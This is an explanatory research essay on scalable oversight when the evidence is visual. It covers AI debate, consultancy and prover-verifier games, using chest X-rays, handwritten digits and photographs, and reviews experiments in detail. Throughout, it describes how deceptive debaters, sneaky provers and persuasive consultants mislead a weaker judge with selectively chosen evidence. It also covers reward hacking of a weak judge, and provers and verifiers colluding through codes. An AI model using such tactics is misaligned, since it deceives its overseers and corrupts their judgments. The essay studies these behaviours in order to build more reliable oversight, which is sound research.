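# Scalable oversight when the evidence is an image, a scan or a video

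## Why claims about images are hard to check

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let a weaker judge, usually a person, reliably supervise an AI that knows or sees more. Judges need these methods because developers train AI systems to give answers that people or other models rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones that sound true, training rewards any answer that sounds true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. Researchers have tested most such methods on text, mathematics and code. Claims about photographs, medical scans, satellite pictures and video are harder to check because nobody can quote or recompute a visual detail such as a shadow.

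*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of the main methods. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies makes it easy for the opponent to win, so both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They let debaters choose their own answers, and the two may even agree. Many later experimenters have instead assigned the wrong answer to one debater so that every debate includes a lie.

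Debate is often compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer half of the time. Their judges answered questions about a story that only the human experts had read, and reached 84% accuracy in debates against 74% in consultancies. The difference vanished when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, caution that assigning the consultant's answer at random probably makes consultancy a weak rival. When they let the consultant choose its answer, judges were as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026),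 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges.

A prover-verifier scheme pairs a strong model that supplies evidence for an answer with a weaker one that accepts or rejects it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), the prover is trained to get a particular answer accepted, whether or not it is correct, so the verifier should rely on the prover's message only as far as it can check it independently. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) adds a "sneaky" prover, trained to get wrong solutions accepted. A prover counts as verifiable if its solutions are always correct and convincing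 and no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool the verifier.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Why should an opponent help so much? Irving and colleagues answer with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs yes or no. ("Fast" means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.) Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. With one prover, H can answer yes to a question q whenever

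∃x H(q, x)

which reads: there is a piece of evidence x that the judge accepts. These questions form the class NP. A completed sudoku is a familiar case, slow to find and quick to check. With an opponent the formula becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or: there is an x such that for every reply y the judge still accepts. Alice, the first debater, needs an x that survives everything Bob could say, while Bob needs only one good reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

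The judge doesn't need to read much of such a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a logic circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

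Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The formulas also assume that H correctly judges the small claim left at the end. That is trivial when the claim is about a logic gate, but when it is about a patch of grey on an X-ray, all the difficulty may lie in that final judgment.

### What text offers

A debater who argues about a document can quote it exactly. Michael and colleagues let each debater reveal up to 250 characters of a story per turn, and their software highlighted verified quotations in yellow so that the judge knew the words appeared in the story. On average, a round exposed at most 1.8% of the story. Irving and colleagues think that debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie. Images can meet this condition, since software can copy a patch of a scan as exactly as a sentence. But somebody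 still has to say what the patch shows, because it contains only brightness values rather than words the judge can read. Debaters can also slant an argument using honest excerpts from either medium. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points to evidence that language models can manipulate beliefs through their use of evidence without relying on directly false claims.

No calculation that a judge could redo leads from the grey levels of an X-ray to the word "nodule". A second reader can look again, but that only adds another opinion. By contrast, a judge who doubts a line of algebra can rework it, and a critic of a computer program can name an input on which it fails. Known answers also let researchers score the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker judge's verdicts,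 and kept the correct answers back for measurement. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. The critic needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

Image excerpts are also hard to check because a small reduction in size can make them unrecognisable, whereas a sentence cut from a story is usually still a sentence. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, studied the smallest images that people can recognise. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the experimenters cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution, step by step, until more than half of the viewers failed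 to identify the object. Between the smallest version that most people could name and the slightly smaller one that they could not, the share of viewers who succeeded fell by 71 percentage points on average. A debater who can show the judge only a few small patches may therefore convey a great deal or almost nothing, depending on a thin strip at the edge of a patch. The study used everyday objects, and a patch of a chest X-ray may mean nothing to a lay judge at any size.

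### Presence, absence, counts and impressions

This problem affects some visual claims more than others. "There is a nodule here" (a nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung, sometimes an early cancer) is a claim of presence. A prover can support it by marking or cropping the part of the image said to show the nodule. The marked region corresponds to x in the formulas above. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) starts from the view that people verify a radiology report more easily when each finding is linked to its region of the image, although its system marks parts of the anatomy rather than the exact outline of a lesion.

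People also mark locations in images imprecisely. For *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024), radiologists drew boxes around the findings in a public collection of chest X-rays. When two radiologists boxed the same finding, the median overlap was 0.53, measured as the area shared by both sets of boxes divided by the total area they covered.

"There is no nodule" is a claim about every part of the image, so no box around one part can support it. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) lists "No pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall) among the phrases for which a system should draw no box. The PadChest-GR reports contain 3,422 negative findings. Most reports with a negative finding have only one, typically equivalent to "no other significant findings", which applies to the whole image.

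The claim that no region of a lung scan shows a nodule is easier to check when the judge hears from an opponent, who can refute it by pointing to one region that does. The judge then has to look at only that region instead of the whole scan. But this depends on the opponent finding the nodule. If the opponent misses it, perhaps because both debaters are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the judge can mistake the lack of an objection for evidence that the lung is clear.

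Counts fall between these cases because a debater can split them. Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as their example, but an aerial photograph of a car park works the same way. Alice says there are 400 cars, 230 in the left half and 170 in the right. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be too, so Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds, the dispute concerns about a thousandth of the picture, and the judge has only had to add. The debaters need a rule for cars that straddle a cut, and they must stop before the pieces become too small to read.

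Radiologists' overall impressions of an image can carry a weak but real signal of cancer even when they can't point to anything that supports them, which makes those impressions hard to check. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw mammograms (breast X-rays) for half a second. They detected abnormality better than chance, but were no better than chance at marking where it was. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier studies in which radiologists beat chance even on images with no visible lesion, such as the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or a mammogram from three years before the cancer appeared.

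Some routine findings are also hard to tie to one part of an image. In PadChest-GR, 11.7% of the positive findings have no bounding box, often because they are diffuse or affect the whole picture, as low bone density does. A debater could break an impression into many faint signs, but Irving and colleagues expect people to judge such cumulative arguments poorly. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each sign, and that an opponent be allowed to attack a weak sign only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They leave it to experiments to determine whether this would work.

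### The nodule before a lay judge

Suppose a judge with no medical training must decide whether a chest X-ray shows a nodule in the right lung. In a consultancy, a consultant argues for an assigned answer. If that answer is "yes", the consultant circles a faint round shadow and says its edge is too sharp for it to be anything else. The judge can confirm that the shadow is there and perhaps that its edge is sharp, but has to trust the consultant that such a shadow means a nodule. A consultant assigned "no" has an easier task, because it can call the lungs clear and a judge who does not know what to look for will find nothing to object to. The consultant is wrong half of the time, so a judge who always believes it does no better than chance.

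In a debate, Alice draws the same circle. Bob replies that the shadow is a nipple, which can appear on a chest X-ray as a round spot, and that there is a matching spot at the same height on the other side. Judging what the shadow is takes training, but a lay judge can compare two places on the image to check whether the spots match. Bob's reply fails if there is no matching spot, and if there is one, Alice has to explain it. If Alice instead opens with "the lungs are clear", Bob circles the spot himself and the debate continues from there.

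A debate about a scan can still fail to settle the question. Bob may say that a shadow is a blood vessel seen end-on, and Alice that it is too large for one, until they disagree only about how an edge looks and have no finer detail to point to. Doctors also disagree at that level. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (Rudolph, Fink and colleagues, 2021), nine physicians rated 563 chest X-rays for four conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.4 for suspicious nodules and just over 0.7 for pneumothorax.

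How the judge uses a critic's arguments also matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that on code and logic puzzles, a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's words as claims to verify. In the other two, the judge only summarised them as testimony. A judge who cannot read X-rays has little except testimony to go on, unless a debater finds something in the image that the judge can check.

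### Three handicaps

A judge may be weaker than the AI because it cannot see the image. Experimenters often impose this handicap on purpose, since it is easy to create with today's models and people. Irving and colleagues describe it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and in their first test the judge saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The handicap is an imperfect stand-in for an AI that understands more than its judge, because showing the judge the picture would remove it. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat unaided judging when they hid the source article from the judge. The results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information, as in their college-level questions about images.

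A judge who sees the image may lack the skill to read it, and looking longer may not help much. Raat and colleagues showed mammograms to 23 untrained people, who performed at chance whether they had half a second or unlimited time. However, they were asked for a first impression and took only about four seconds when there was no limit, so the study did not test the effect of prolonged looking. In Rudolph and colleagues' experiment, residents from other specialties spent an average of 17.9 hours on X-rays that radiology residents read in 7.7, yet they still appear to have missed more cases of pneumonia, pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs. Skilled judges can also make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence.

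The remaining handicap is lack of time. *Multi-View Soft Attention-Based Model for the Classification of Lung Cancer-Associated Disabilities* describes a standard collection of 1,018 chest CT scans containing 244,527 images, or about 240 per scan. Radiologists sorted the nodules in these scans by whether they reached 3 millimetres. Irving and colleagues imagine a 10-gigapixel photograph of the sky, which would fill ten thousand one-megapixel screens. The complexity analogy fits a judge who lacks time best, because a radiologist who cannot search every slice can still assess the one that a debater names. A judge can also have more than one handicap. A patient with a copy of their own CT scan lacks both skill and time, while a specialist who hears the scan described over the telephone has the skill but cannot see the images.

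## Debate by revealing pixels

The first experiment on AI debate used images because language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in words. Irving and colleagues designed a game using MNIST, a standard collection of small white-on-black images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see the whole digit, while the judge sees only a few pixels that the debaters choose to reveal. A program copies those pixels from the image, so they are always genuine, and a dishonest debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

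### The digit game

Before any debate took place, Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network. They showed it only a few pixels of each digit, picked at random from those that were not black, and it learned to score each of the ten possible digits. With six random pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time.

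They then froze the judge so that it would not learn from the debates. Training it further on them would have required the correct label for each picture, and debate is meant to work without those labels.

Each game began with one debater naming the true digit and the other naming a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen six (or four). The debater whose digit then had the higher score won, regardless of the scores for the other eight digits. In one game that Irving and colleagues describe, the picture shows a 5 and Alice claims that it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and the judge picks 5.

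The debaters were not trained; a program chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing software that tries many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have turned out well so far. It ran 10,000 of these continuations, called rollouts, for every move and used the judge to score each one. The debaters therefore had access to the judge's exact response to any set of pixels. Irving and colleagues meant this to represent the limit that well-trained debaters might approach.

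The liar also got to pick the best lie. For each picture, the program played nine games, one for each wrong digit, and the honest player lost if any of the nine lies won. Tree search is partly random, and taking the best of nine noisy results favours the liar, so the program ran each game three times and averaged the results. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time with averaging and 87.7% without it.

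| Pixels revealed | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie not named in advance | Honest debater wins, lie named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

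The judge does much better with pixels chosen in a debate than with random ones, even though half of the debate pixels come from a debater trying to deceive the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. For example, a picture of a 5 has strokes where a 6 has none, and an honest debater who can see the whole picture can find them.

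### Naming the lie in advance

Much of the improvement depends on precommitment, the rule that a debater must name its answer before showing evidence and cannot change it. When Irving and colleagues ran the game without this rule, the liar won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was any wrong digit. The honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the honest debater also had to move first, it won only 51.0% of four-pixel games, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels.

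A liar who has not named a digit can start with a pixel that fits several digits, wait for the reply, and then argue for whichever wrong digit the reply has weakened least. Once the liar has said "6", the honest debater can choose every pixel from places where a 6 would be black. The judge's task is also easier, because it compares two digits instead of ten. Precommitment narrows what a short debate has to cover, which Irving and colleagues see as the reason short debates can be powerful at all.

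Precommitment also makes it matter less who goes first. Whoever moves second can respond to what the other has shown, which gave the honest debater an advantage of 17 percentage points in the four-pixel game without precommitment and about 3 with it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, recommend this comparison as a way to spot unreliable debates. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it would also work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

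The lies that still succeeded were mostly 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. With random pixels the judge's mistakes showed no such pattern, so the debate itself must have produced it. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that debaters may reveal only non-black pixels. Closing the two gaps in a 5 gives something like an 8, and closing the top of a 4 gives something like a 9. The honest debater isn't allowed to reveal the black pixels in those gaps, which distinguish the true digit from the lie. This is a small example of the difficulty with claims of absence, although here a change in the rules might remove it, since a single black pixel where an 8 must be white would be enough to rule out the 8.

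### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where three people could play a similar game with a photograph of either a cat or a dog. Only the two debaters see the photograph. They can talk to the judge freely and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, but both their statements and their rectangles may be false. Each debater may also reveal one pixel per game, which the software guarantees is genuine. Since people may prefer to tell the truth, chance decides which debater has to lie.

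Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says so, draws a small thin rectangle, and claims that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob has to explain the green, so he says the animal is a dog in a meadow and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob now has to invent more details of the meadow, and each one is another claim about the colours at particular places. Eventually they disagree about one pixel that Bob can't explain away, and Alice reveals it.

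Each debater can reveal only one pixel, but they can establish the colours of hundreds without revealing any. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, the judge can take the colour as agreed. Only the length of the conversation limits how many colours they can establish this way.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and report that the honest player tended to win. They usually had to slow down the judge's questions to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed and consistent lie is hard. They published no count of games or wins, and left formal experiments for later. Some of the honest player's advantage may have come from human liars being slow. An AI could first imagine a complete photograph of a dog, then describe it as fast as an honest debater describes the real photograph. The AI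 would still lose if the judge checked a pixel where the two photographs clearly differ.

Revealing a pixel can't settle some disputes about the photograph. Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but one pale pixel could be a whisker, a white hair or a reflection. The debaters may also agree that a patch is dark but disagree about whether it is a nose or the fur on the animal's chest. Revealing the patch won't resolve this, so the judge needs to know what noses look like or find something else that the two explanations predict differently. Kovařík and Carey attribute the strength of such debates to the commitments debaters make. A debater who calls a brown patch a dog's ear can lose later by contradicting that claim, even if no pixel could have refuted it when it was made.

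### A judge who forgets that someone chose the evidence

The digit judge was trained on randomly chosen pixels, and it treated the debaters' pixels as if they too were chosen at random. Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical model of debate with a similar judge. In their "feature debates", the world is a long list of features, such as pixels, and each argument truthfully reveals the value of one feature. After each debater has revealed N features, the judge works out the most reasonable answer given those values, but doesn't take into account that debaters trying to win chose which features to reveal.

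If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater wins by revealing all of them. If it depends on even one more, the judge may end up completely wrong. Suppose the debate is about whether K particular pixels are all white, that they are, and that K is greater than N. The honest debater has to reveal all K, while the liar only has to reveal irrelevant pixels until the game ends. Some of the K are then still hidden, and the judge still thinks one of them is probably black. A judge who kept the rules in mind would wonder why the liar never revealed a black pixel among the K.

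Debate can also fail when the judge has to decide whether the number of white pixels is odd or even, because the odds stay at fifty-fifty until the last pixel is revealed. A dishonest debater can also raise a point that looks fatal but has a good answer, so that the honest debater uses up a turn giving it. Kovařík and Carey chose these cases to be difficult, and handwritten digits are easier because many different small sets of pixels identify a 5. But their first example shows that the frozen judge didn't take into account that debaters choose which pixels to reveal, and it suggests training a judge on debates so that it can learn to do so.

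### Adding a consultant

The 2018 experiment also compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, which almost any well-informed helper might beat. A fairer comparison would be with a consultant that sees the picture, chooses which digit to argue for (as Elasky and colleagues recommend), and reveals the pixels that support it.

*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* made this comparison with a coarser version of the digit game, which divides each picture into 36 square cells and shows the judge four of them. The judge picked the right digit about 95% of the time with debate and about 90% with consultancy, which seemed to support debate. In August 2026, a much larger reworking of the same game was less favourable to debate.

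The reworking used three sets of pictures: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The experimenters also made a "whitened" version of each set, giving six variants in total. Whitening gives all ten classes the same average picture and the same simple correlations between pixels, so that a judge has to recognise more complicated patterns. A mask is a choice of four cells, and each picture has 58,905 possible masks.

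Write J(c | m) for the probability that the judge gives to class c after seeing mask m. The consultant searches for

max over c and m of J(c | m)

which means that it looks through every class and every mask for the combination that convinces the judge most. In the debate, Alice names a class and Bob acts purely as a critic. If she picks two cells, x, and he then picks two, y, her best class is the one that achieves

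max over c and x, min over y, of J(c | x, y)

Alice looks for cells that will keep the judge favoring her answer whatever Bob reveals. This matches the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) from complexity theory, with "best choice" replacing "there is" and "worst reply" replacing "for every". In another version, they take turns revealing single cells. With so few cells, a computer can search every possible game, so both players play perfectly against a frozen judge, whereas the 2018 tree search only approximated perfect play.

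The experimenters scored the result in two ways. Selection accuracy is the share of pictures for which Alice (or the consultant) names the right class. Judge accuracy is the share for which the judge's own top choice is right. The two can differ because Alice may name the right class while Bob's cells leave the judge confused. If developers use debate to train an AI and then rely on its answers, selection accuracy matters more. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) likewise argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment, although the earlier debate experiments relied on it.

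### How hard the agent tries

The reworking also varied the agents' strength by quantilizing, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market that ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by score and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. No action is then more than ten times as likely as under ordinary random choice, so rare and disastrous actions stay fairly rare.

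A quantilized consultant ranks all masks by how well they support a class and shows one from the top k. When k is 1, it shows the most persuasive mask. The consultant is weakest when k is 58,905, which includes every mask. It then shows a mask at random, without selecting evidence, and names the class that the judge would favour on average across all masks.

The poll did very well in the frozen-judge results. The last two columns give selection accuracy for agents at full strength, with single-cell turns in the debate.

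| Pictures | Classifier that sees everything | Judge, one random mask | Poll over all masks | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
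| CIFAR10, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant grew stronger, its answers got worse on all six variants, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. On the whitened clothing pictures, the perfect consultant was right less often than the judge was with one random mask. Tens of thousands of masks always include a few that make the judge very confident in a false answer, and a consultant that chooses masks only to convince the judge will find them.

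Debate results changed little as the debaters got stronger. At full strength, debate scored between 4.0 points below the poll and 1.8 points above it, and it beat the perfect consultant on all six variants, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. Equally matched debaters never beat the poll by more than 2.9 points at any strength, and on four of the six variants their largest margin was less than one point.

The experimenters conclude that Bob acts mainly as a regulariser, meaning something that stops an optimiser from exploiting the quirks of its target. A very misleading mask probably needs four particular cells, and Alice controls only two. Bob will not choose the other two for her, so she does better with a class that most masks support, which is usually the true one. This is useful, but it falls short of the complexity analogy, in which an opponent lets a judge settle questions it could not otherwise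 settle. If the debates had worked that way, their accuracy should have risen well above the poll's, towards that of the classifier that sees the whole image. Such accuracy was possible with four cells, because when the experimenters let a helper pick the mask that best supported the full-view classifier's answer, the judge came within 2.3 points of that classifier's accuracy on every variant. A choice of four cells can lead this judge to almost any correct answer, though the consultant's results suggest that it can also lead the judge to many wrong ones.

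Debate does less well when measured by judge accuracy. With each method at its best strength, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on four of the six variants. A stronger Bob made Alice's answers more honest but also made the revealed cells harder for the judge to read. Bob picks half of the cells in a debate, and he picks them to hurt Alice's case even when she is right, which is a serious handicap for the judge when only four cells are revealed.

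### Judges trained on the game

The frozen judge could not adapt to attempts to fool it. In another set of runs, the experimenters trained judges on the games themselves. At each step, the agents chose their best play against the current judge from 1,296 candidates per picture, and the experimenters then updated the judge towards the true label. The agents next looked for weaknesses in the updated judge, so it kept training on plays that targeted its latest weaknesses.

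The advantage of debate disappeared. On MNIST, when the judge could also see which class the agent had named, consultancy reached 94.4%, and debates in which each side showed two cells at once reached 93.3% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. On the whitened clothing pictures, both methods scored about 75 or 76%. Debates with four single-cell turns did roughly 4 to 10 points worse than either. The experimenters have no clear explanation, though the search covered a much smaller share of the possible games with four turns, which may have contributed. Longer exchanges may also add little in other settings. In the code and logic tasks of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

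These judges had mostly learned to believe Alice unless the visible cells showed that she was lying. A judge that believed everything would give her no reason to name the right class, but with four cells, this check was enough to keep her honest on most MNIST pictures. It mattered little who had revealed which cell, since judges trained on the same cells with the debaters' identities shuffled did about equally well. Identities helped much only when the judge could not see Alice's claim, raising judge accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3% in the game with two cells each.

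Irving and colleagues had refused to train their judge during debates because that takes correct labels. The 2026 experimenters trained theirs on correct labels anyway. They accept that this is unrealistic, since a real judge would be a human or a model that imitates human judgment, and developers can train such a judge only to a limited extent without creating new alignment problems. They defend the procedure as a test of the theory, because the complexity argument assumes a judge whose only weakness is limited computing power. If debate beats consultancy with a gullible judge but only ties with a trained one, then the judge's gullibility explains debate's advantage. That inference seems right for these games, but the advantage still has some value, because human judges are also partly gullible and nobody can train them against every trick that a strong AI might discover.

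High accuracy after training is weak evidence that the judge uses the pictures as a person would. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) constructs an example where a judge that receives features from both debaters classifies perfectly, even though none of the features it uses carries any information about the class on its own.

### When both debaters give the same answer

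Irving and colleagues consider it a strength of their proposal that both debaters may name the same answer, because neither is then rewarded for deceiving the judge. Their own experiment assigned one debater to lie, so the two never gave the same answer. This did happen in 2026, under a rule that required Bob to name a class right after Alice and based the score on how much the judge preferred her class to his.

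The rule was supposed to stop Bob from criticising without offering anything better. But if Alice has named the right class, Bob's safest move is to name it too. The difference between their scores is then zero whatever the judge sees, so neither has any reason to reveal useful cells. When the judge couldn't see the claims, its accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below what a judge gets from one random mask, even though Alice was right in up to 94% of cases. When the judge could see her claim, accuracy returned to 94% (in the game with two cells each), which hides the problem without making the evidence more informative.

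To prevent this, the experimenters let Bob name his class only after all four cells are visible. He still has to offer an alternative, but he can't make the game pointless at the start. With this change, judge accuracy in the runs with hidden claims rose to 87.8%. So requiring precommitment from the debater who makes the claim is valuable, but requiring it from the one who attacks the claim can be harmful. Another option is to force the two to disagree, but for open-ended questions it is hard to define when two answers really differ.

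The experimenters also tried a more obvious-looking design, training some judges only to say whether Alice's claim was correct. The accuracy of Alice's answers fell to chance or not far above it, even though the judges' training error kept going down. Presumably a judge can become very good at this task by expecting Alice to be wrong, and then she gains nothing by being right. Judges trained to give a probability for each of the ten classes did not have this problem, but there is no such list of classes for a question like "What is wrong with this scan?"

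### How far digits and small classifiers carry

Together, the two experiments support the claim that an opponent protects a fixed judge from evidence chosen to mislead it. The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% is weak evidence that an opponent also lets the judge answer harder questions, because it compares debate with showing the judge one small set of random pixels. In the similar game of 2026, polling the judge over many random masks did about as well as debate.

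Polling, however, suits digits unusually well, because almost any four cells of a handwritten 5 give some evidence of which digit it is. A small nodule occupies only a few of the roughly 240 slices in a chest CT scan. Most random patches would show healthy tissue, so a poll would tend to come out as "no nodule" whether there was one or not. Someone has to point the judge to the right place, so debate might improve on random evidence by much more than it did in these experiments. Polling also requires more judgments than a person can be expected to make. On CIFAR10, 144 random masks gave nearly the same accuracy as all 58,905, but no radiologist will give even 144 separate opinions on fragments of one scan.

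The judges in both experiments were small image classifiers that could not follow an argument. In the cat-or-dog game, the players argue mostly through statements about what a patch is and what would follow if it were something else. The 2026 experiment let the agents attach a one-bit signal to every cell, as a minimal substitute for words. Accuracy hardly changed, and the agents used the signals mainly to repeat which class Alice had named. That result may reflect the judge's situation more than the value of arguments. A judge with unlimited computing power who sees only four cells could work out every argument from those cells without help. Arguments should help most when the judge can see the evidence but lacks the time or skill to interpret it, as a lay person does with an X-ray, and neither experiment put a judge in that position.

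## Provers that select regions for a verifier

In the digit games, the judge saw evidence from both players at once. In another line of research, a single prover picks part of an image, and the verifier answers from that part alone, without knowing whether the prover wanted to help or to mislead. Researchers can measure how often each kind of prover succeeds and use the two rates to estimate how much information the selected parts carry about the answer.

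### Telling the verifier where to look

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* tests this on a task called FindThePlus. Each picture is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, which is three squares wide and either red or blue. The prover sees the whole grid and always argues that the plus is blue. It sends the verifier 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into positions for four windows, each covering a quarter of the picture. The verifier then uses what appears in the windows to decide whether the plus is blue.

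The two networks learned to use the numbers as coordinates, although nobody specified what the numbers should mean. If there is a blue plus, the prover directs the verifier to it. Otherwise, it directs the verifier to the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects that patch.

High accuracy during training would be weak evidence that the verifier checks anything, because it could have learned to spot some quirk in the messages that accompany true claims. To test this, the experimenters froze the verifier, then trained the prover further against it and, in a separate attack, adjusted the 32 numbers directly to make acceptance as likely as possible. The verifier still accepted every true claim, and it rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with adjusted numbers. In comparison, a verifier that had been trained with an always-helpful prover accepted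 every false claim. (The paper calls these rejection rates both precision and specificity. They must be specificity, because half the pictures have a blue plus, so a verifier that accepts everything would have a precision of 50%, not the reported zero.) The results come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier performed best, and its performance fluctuated throughout training. Training can therefore produce a robust verifier, but it may not do so reliably.

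The paper also analyses what happens when the prover and verifier commit to their strategies in different orders. The order here is about who first fixes a general policy for all pictures, not who first reveals a pixel, as in the digit game.

If the prover commits first, its best policy is to send meaningless messages. Honest messages would teach the verifier to reject every picture without a blue plus, and the prover's scoring rule penalizes those confident rejections heavily. With meaningless messages, the verifier can do no better than fifty-fifty on every picture, which the prover prefers. The paper calls this "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the picture, every equilibrium is a reliable protocol. The verifier accepts only evidence that cannot be faked, and the prover does best by supplying it whenever it exists. If both commit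 at once, a reliable protocol is stable, but so is an outcome where the verifier ignores the prover. A verifier that knows the picture before choosing its policy needs no evidence, because it can choose to always give that picture's correct answer.

These results are mathematical, and the paper works out how training proceeds only for a toy problem with a one-bit input. The image experiment alternated updates between the two networks and did not compare different training orders. Still, the theory suggests that a human overseer should settle what counts as good evidence before the prover learns to argue.

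### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

FindThePlus has a perfect strategy because a plus fits inside a window and its colour determines the answer. Most questions about images have no such strategy if the verifier may see only a small patch. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* covers these cases and splits the prover into two, Merlin and Morgana. Merlin picks a patch to help the verifier, Arthur, name the correct class, while Morgana picks a patch from the same picture to make him name a wrong one. Arthur sees one patch at a time, does not know which prover sent it, and may answer "don't know".

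Merlin alone would not be enough, because he and Arthur could agree on a code. Suppose there are 100 pictures of boats and 100 of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin sends a patch of sea for each boat and a patch of sky for each island. Arthur learns the code and classifies all 200 correctly, although sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Morgana breaks the code by sending sky from the boat pictures and sea from the island pictures, and Arthur gets all 200 wrong. Since he can't tell who sent a patch, his only protection is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send a feature that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class, such as a hull or a palm tree.

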